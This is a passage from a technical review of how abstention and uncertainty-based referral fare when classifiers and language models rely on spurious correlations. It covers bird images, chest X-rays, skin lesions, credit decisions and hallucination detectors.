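For example, suppose a classifier makes 45 errors on 900 birds with their usual background and 40 errors on 100 minority birds. With abstention, it answers 800 pictures and gets 45 wrong, so it keeps 45 of its 85 errors and 755 of its 915 correct answers. Under the reference, the minority birds keep the same fractions of their errors and correct answers, which leaves about 21 errors and 50 correct answers and lowers their error rate from 40% to 30%. If the real system's error rate on these birds is above 30%, they have gained less than their share of the improvement.

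On all five datasets, the worst group did substantially worse than under this reference. The paper also proves a necessary condition for the worst group to match or beat the reference at every threshold, provided that group's accuracy starts above 50%. With the example's error rates of 5% and 40%, toss-up predictions must be at least eight times as common in the minority group as among the other birds. A strong shortcut makes this unlikely, because it produces confident errors instead of toss-ups.

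The problem also occurs in models that were never trained on the skewed data. Sahoo and colleagues tested image-and-text models with two sets of class names, one containing only "waterbird" and "landbird" and the other containing 200 species. The table gives the selective risk overall, then for the worst group, using the gap between the two largest logits as the score.

| Model and class names | About 90% answered | About 80% answered | About 70% answered |
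|---|---|---|---|
| LAION CLIP, two names | 37.2% / 73.0% | 36.2% / 76.7% | 34.7% / 78.6% |
| SigLIP, two names | 14.6% / 51.2% | 12.2% / 52.3% | 10.3% / 52.7% |
| LAION CLIP, 200 species | 10.0% / 30.0% | 7.3% / 25.7% | 5.0% / 21.4% |

Abstaining more reduced the overall risk in every row. In the first two rows, where the model was wrong on more than half of the worst group, abstaining more increased that group's risk. In the third, where the model was usually right, every group could benefit. These results match the theorem's prediction, although real margins may not satisfy its conditions exactly.

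Changing the score can make coverage more equal across groups, but so can adding random noise, which weakens any link between score and group. Sahoo and colleagues therefore compare each alternative score with noisy versions of the original score. The maximum logit passed this test on Waterbirds. It failed on NICO++ with OpenAI's version of CLIP, where a noisy version of the original score gave coverage at least as equal and errors at least as low. More equal coverage is therefore weak evidence that a score has stopped depending on the background in a harmful way.

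Jones and colleagues had more success when they trained models with group DRO, which protects the groups with the highest loss. Accuracy on the worst groups then rose consistently as coverage fell, at a rate close to the reference, though small gaps remained on Waterbirds and the X-rays. Abstention worked well here only after training had removed much of the disparity between groups, and group DRO needs nuisance labels to do that.

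Later work found similar disparities between groups of people. *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) reports that abstaining on uncertain predictions improved performance on an income prediction task, but false-negative rates still differed by up to 40 percentage points, with the largest gap between white men and Black women. In *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography* (2021), uncertainty measures with similar overall results affected racial groups and scanner types differently. These studies don't isolate a shortcut as the cause, but they show that an average over all patients or applicants can hide differences between groups.

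### Chest X-rays with a known shortcut

The X-rays in Jones and colleagues' study provide the most direct medical test of the third premise. The classifier had to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lung. As with pneumothorax, doctors often treat it with a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to look for the drain or another support device. The researchers selected training images so that the presence of a device matched the diagnosis in 90% of them. Only 5,467 of the 112,100 training images showed an effusion without a device, and this group may include the untreated patients.

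Withholding the least confident predictions raised this group's accuracy slightly at first and then lowered it, and accuracy stayed well below the group-agnostic reference at every threshold. The group's margin distribution had roughly the same shape as that for all patients but was shifted towards confident errors. Jones and colleagues prove that, for a wide class of distributions, such a shift is enough to keep the worst group's accuracy at or below the reference at every threshold.

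The test is limited because selecting the images strengthened the correlation relative to the original collection, every image belonged to a known class, and the only scores tested were confidence-based. No study appears to have measured whether a feature-based detector, such as the Mahalanobis score, reduces errors from a shortcut that a medical classifier is known to have learned.

Anthony and Kamnitsas come fairly close with their images of skin lesions and breast ultrasound, although their classifiers had not seen the rulers and annotations in training and so could not have learned them as shortcuts. The Mahalanobis score was better than the MSP at finding images with these artefacts but worse at finding wrong diagnoses. Its AUROC for telling right diagnoses from wrong ones was between 52.2% and 62.1%, compared with 62.0% to 66.3% for the MSP.

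They then withheld the predictions with low scores and examined the rest. Using the MSP made the remaining diagnoses more accurate but barely reduced the share of images with artefacts. Of the remaining artefact images, a larger proportion than before were diagnosed correctly only because of the artefact. Those diagnoses could become wrong if the link between artefact and disease changed. The Mahalanobis score removed more of the artefact images, but the remaining diagnoses could be less accurate than when no predictions were withheld. Applying both scores in turn gave the most trustworthy predictions but meant withholding more of them.

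Broader medical benchmarks test how well confidence scores detect errors, but they don't isolate errors caused by a shortcut. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that confidence scores could identify some errors, with an AUROC above 75% on every dataset, and that no advanced method consistently beat the maximum softmax probability (MSP). Bungert and Kobelke (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, compared scores on four biomedical tasks under a range of distribution shifts. None reliably prevented silent failures, which are errors the score doesn't flag. The MSP also did well outside medicine. Jaeger, Lüth and Klein (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, found it the best method overall at catching classification errors.

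### The people who take over

A system can easily reach a low selective risk by handing over enough cases. *Incorporating Uncertainty in Learning to Defer Algorithms for Safe Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (2021) describes networks that learn during training which patients to refer to an expert. For pneumothorax, the diagnostic network alone had an F1 score of 0.63. (F1 combines the share of diagnosed cases that are real with the share of real cases found.) To reach 0.84 on the patients who were not referred, the new method had to refer 51% of patients and the older one 75%. A hospital using either method would still need doctors to read at least half of its X-rays.

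Learned referral is not necessarily better than a simple uncertainty score. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025), two learned methods referred the right images at first, but chose much worse once they had referred about 15% or 40% of images. Uncertainty scores kept improving the accuracy of the remaining predictions. However, the scores were overconfident, so their values bunched together and the referral rate was very sensitive to the threshold.

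How much a referral helps depends on what the reviewer does with it. In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2025) compare withholding an uncertain prediction with showing it alongside a warning. They analyse both under UK law, using hypothetical systems for consumer credit and for predicting reoffending. If a model has less data on one group, withholding can mean that one of two equally creditworthy applicants gets a quick decision with AI assistance, while the other waits for a loan officer to decide alone. Sargeant and colleagues argue that both designs risk unlawful discrimination, but that a warning is legally preferable because the decision-maker can still see the prediction.

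It is unclear whether warnings lead to better decisions, and there is evidence that people often follow a model's recommendation even when it is wrong. This would be a particular concern with errors from spurious correlations. A doctor who sees "no pneumothorax" beside a warning may still give the label some weight, even though the classifier based it only on the absence of a chest drain. Withholding the label prevents this, but only for errors that the detector flags.

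*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) recommends checking scores for spurious correlations, reporting results by group and documenting what happens to referred cases. It also warns that an institution could use uncertainty as a pretext for not serving certain people.

### Language models that should say "I don't know"

For a language model, the prediction to withhold is an answer. Hallucination detectors try to flag answers that are plausible but false, and the model itself can also learn to refuse questions. Both safeguards face the same difficulty as an image detector if a spurious correlation makes the model confident in a false answer.

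Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, planted spurious correlations in training data about 20,000 invented people. Each person had six attributes, including a birth city, a university and an employer. With probability $\rho$, the surname determined an attribute, as when a surname ending in "kov" might suggest a Russian birthplace. Otherwise, the attribute was chosen at random from all possible values. At $\rho = 0$, the surname is uninformative. At $\rho = 0.9$ with 100 possible cities, guessing the birth city from the surname would be right for about 90% of people.

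They trained small language models on texts about half of these people and kept the others for testing. They then tried five detectors:

- Perplexity measures how improbable the model finds the words of its own answer.
- Logit entropy measures how evenly the model spreads probability over the possible next words.
- Window entropy measures the same thing within a short stretch of text.
- An attention score uses patterns in how the model relates words to one another.
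- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to recognise hallucinations from the model's internal states.

Some of these worked well at $\rho = 0$, but their performance fell sharply as $\rho$ increased, and at 0.9 most no longer had reasonable precision. The same happened when the team further trained an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model on the invented people. The paper shows the size of the decline in graphs but doesn't give exact figures in its text.

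Refusal training did not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues trained models to answer "I don't know" to questions about unfamiliar people, then asked them about other unfamiliar people. Stronger correlations lowered the refusal rate and also made the models worse at recalling facts about people in the training data. Models with a billion parameters were no more robust than models with 100 million.

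These tests measure whether a model detects when a person is unfamiliar to it, which is different from detecting when its answer is wrong. If the unfamiliar people follow the same surname rule at $\rho = 0.9$, a guess based on the surname is right about nine times in ten. Refusing all such questions would prevent the errors but also discard many correct answers. The same conflict arises in image classification between flagging unfamiliar images and flagging wrong predictions.

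The paper's theorem has the same conflict. It concerns kernel regression, a simpler kind of model that approximates very wide neural networks. In one region of the input space, the label has a 99% chance of being +1 on one side and a 99% chance of being −1 on the other. In the rest, +1 and −1 are equally likely, so the model can only memorise the labels. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a model that fits all its training data and still generalises will give outputs close to 0.98 or −0.98 for new inputs in the first region. Any confidence threshold below 0.98 therefore accepts them. Those answers are right 99% of the time, so the confidence is justified on average, but the threshold can't catch the remaining 1%, which are the exceptions to the correlation, like landbirds over water.

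### Evidence from real questions

Wang and colleagues also tested four language models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-5, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Nobody knows the strength of each correlation in these models' training data, so the researchers used Wikipedia to estimate it roughly. For each question, they divided the number of articles that mention both the question's subject and the model's answer by the number that mention at least one of them. This overlap is 0.25 if 30 articles mention both and 120 mention at least one.

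As overlap increased, the models rated their answers as more certain and repeated the same answer more often across ten attempts. For the two smaller models, on which the team could run the other detectors, detection became steadily worse. Most detectors were barely better than guessing on the 20% of questions with the most overlap. However, overlap is only a proxy for a spurious correlation. It can also reflect a real connection, and questions with high overlap may differ in other ways.

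In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) provide independent quantitative support. They divided the false answers of two language models by how much each answer depended on the subject of the question. For example, a model might say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. To measure this dependence, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and recorded how much the model's output changed. They called an error "associated" if the output changed more than it did on average for correct answers.

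| | Associated errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number, out of 12,293 questions | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC of detectors | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refusal rate after refusal training | 33% | 82% |

The counts and AUROCs are for LLaMA-3, one of the two models. Part of the difference follows from the definition, since the researchers defined associated errors as those that resemble correct answers on one internal measure. But these errors also resembled correct answers in other parts of the network, which the definition doesn't guarantee.

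An average over all errors would largely hide the detector's weakness on the associated ones. A detector with an AUROC of 0.58 on those errors and 0.90 on the others would have an overall AUROC of about 0.85. Its performance would also depend on which questions people ask. Associated errors made up about 1% of the errors on the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, compared with 29% on the most popular.

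### Detectors that might resist the effect

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the surname experiment in 2026 or tested a new detector on it. However, some detectors use information that a shortcut may affect less.

One approach is to detect the shortcut itself. *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* (2026) studies questions about tables and networks of facts. Its detector combines a measure of how much the model's attention relies on structural shortcuts with one of how well its internal processing matches the meaning of the data. Either measure alone had an AUROC of 0.550 to 0.633, but together they exceeded 0.833. However, the first measure is specific to structured data and might not detect a reliance on surnames.

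Another approach is to consult a second model. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) examines errors that a model repeats every time it is asked the same question. Ordinary detectors handle these errors poorly. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made one of these errors. A probe that also used a second model's internal states detected them much better. This works only if the second model doesn't share the error, and two models trained on similar web text could well share a strong association between a name and a place.

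*Verify when Uncertain* (2025) also found a significant gain from comparing a model's answers with those of a second model, even a weaker one. To save computation, it proposes using the second model only when the first model's answers are moderately consistent. This could leave shortcut errors undetected, because a strong association tends to make the first model give the same wrong answer every time, and the system would accept that answer without running the second model.
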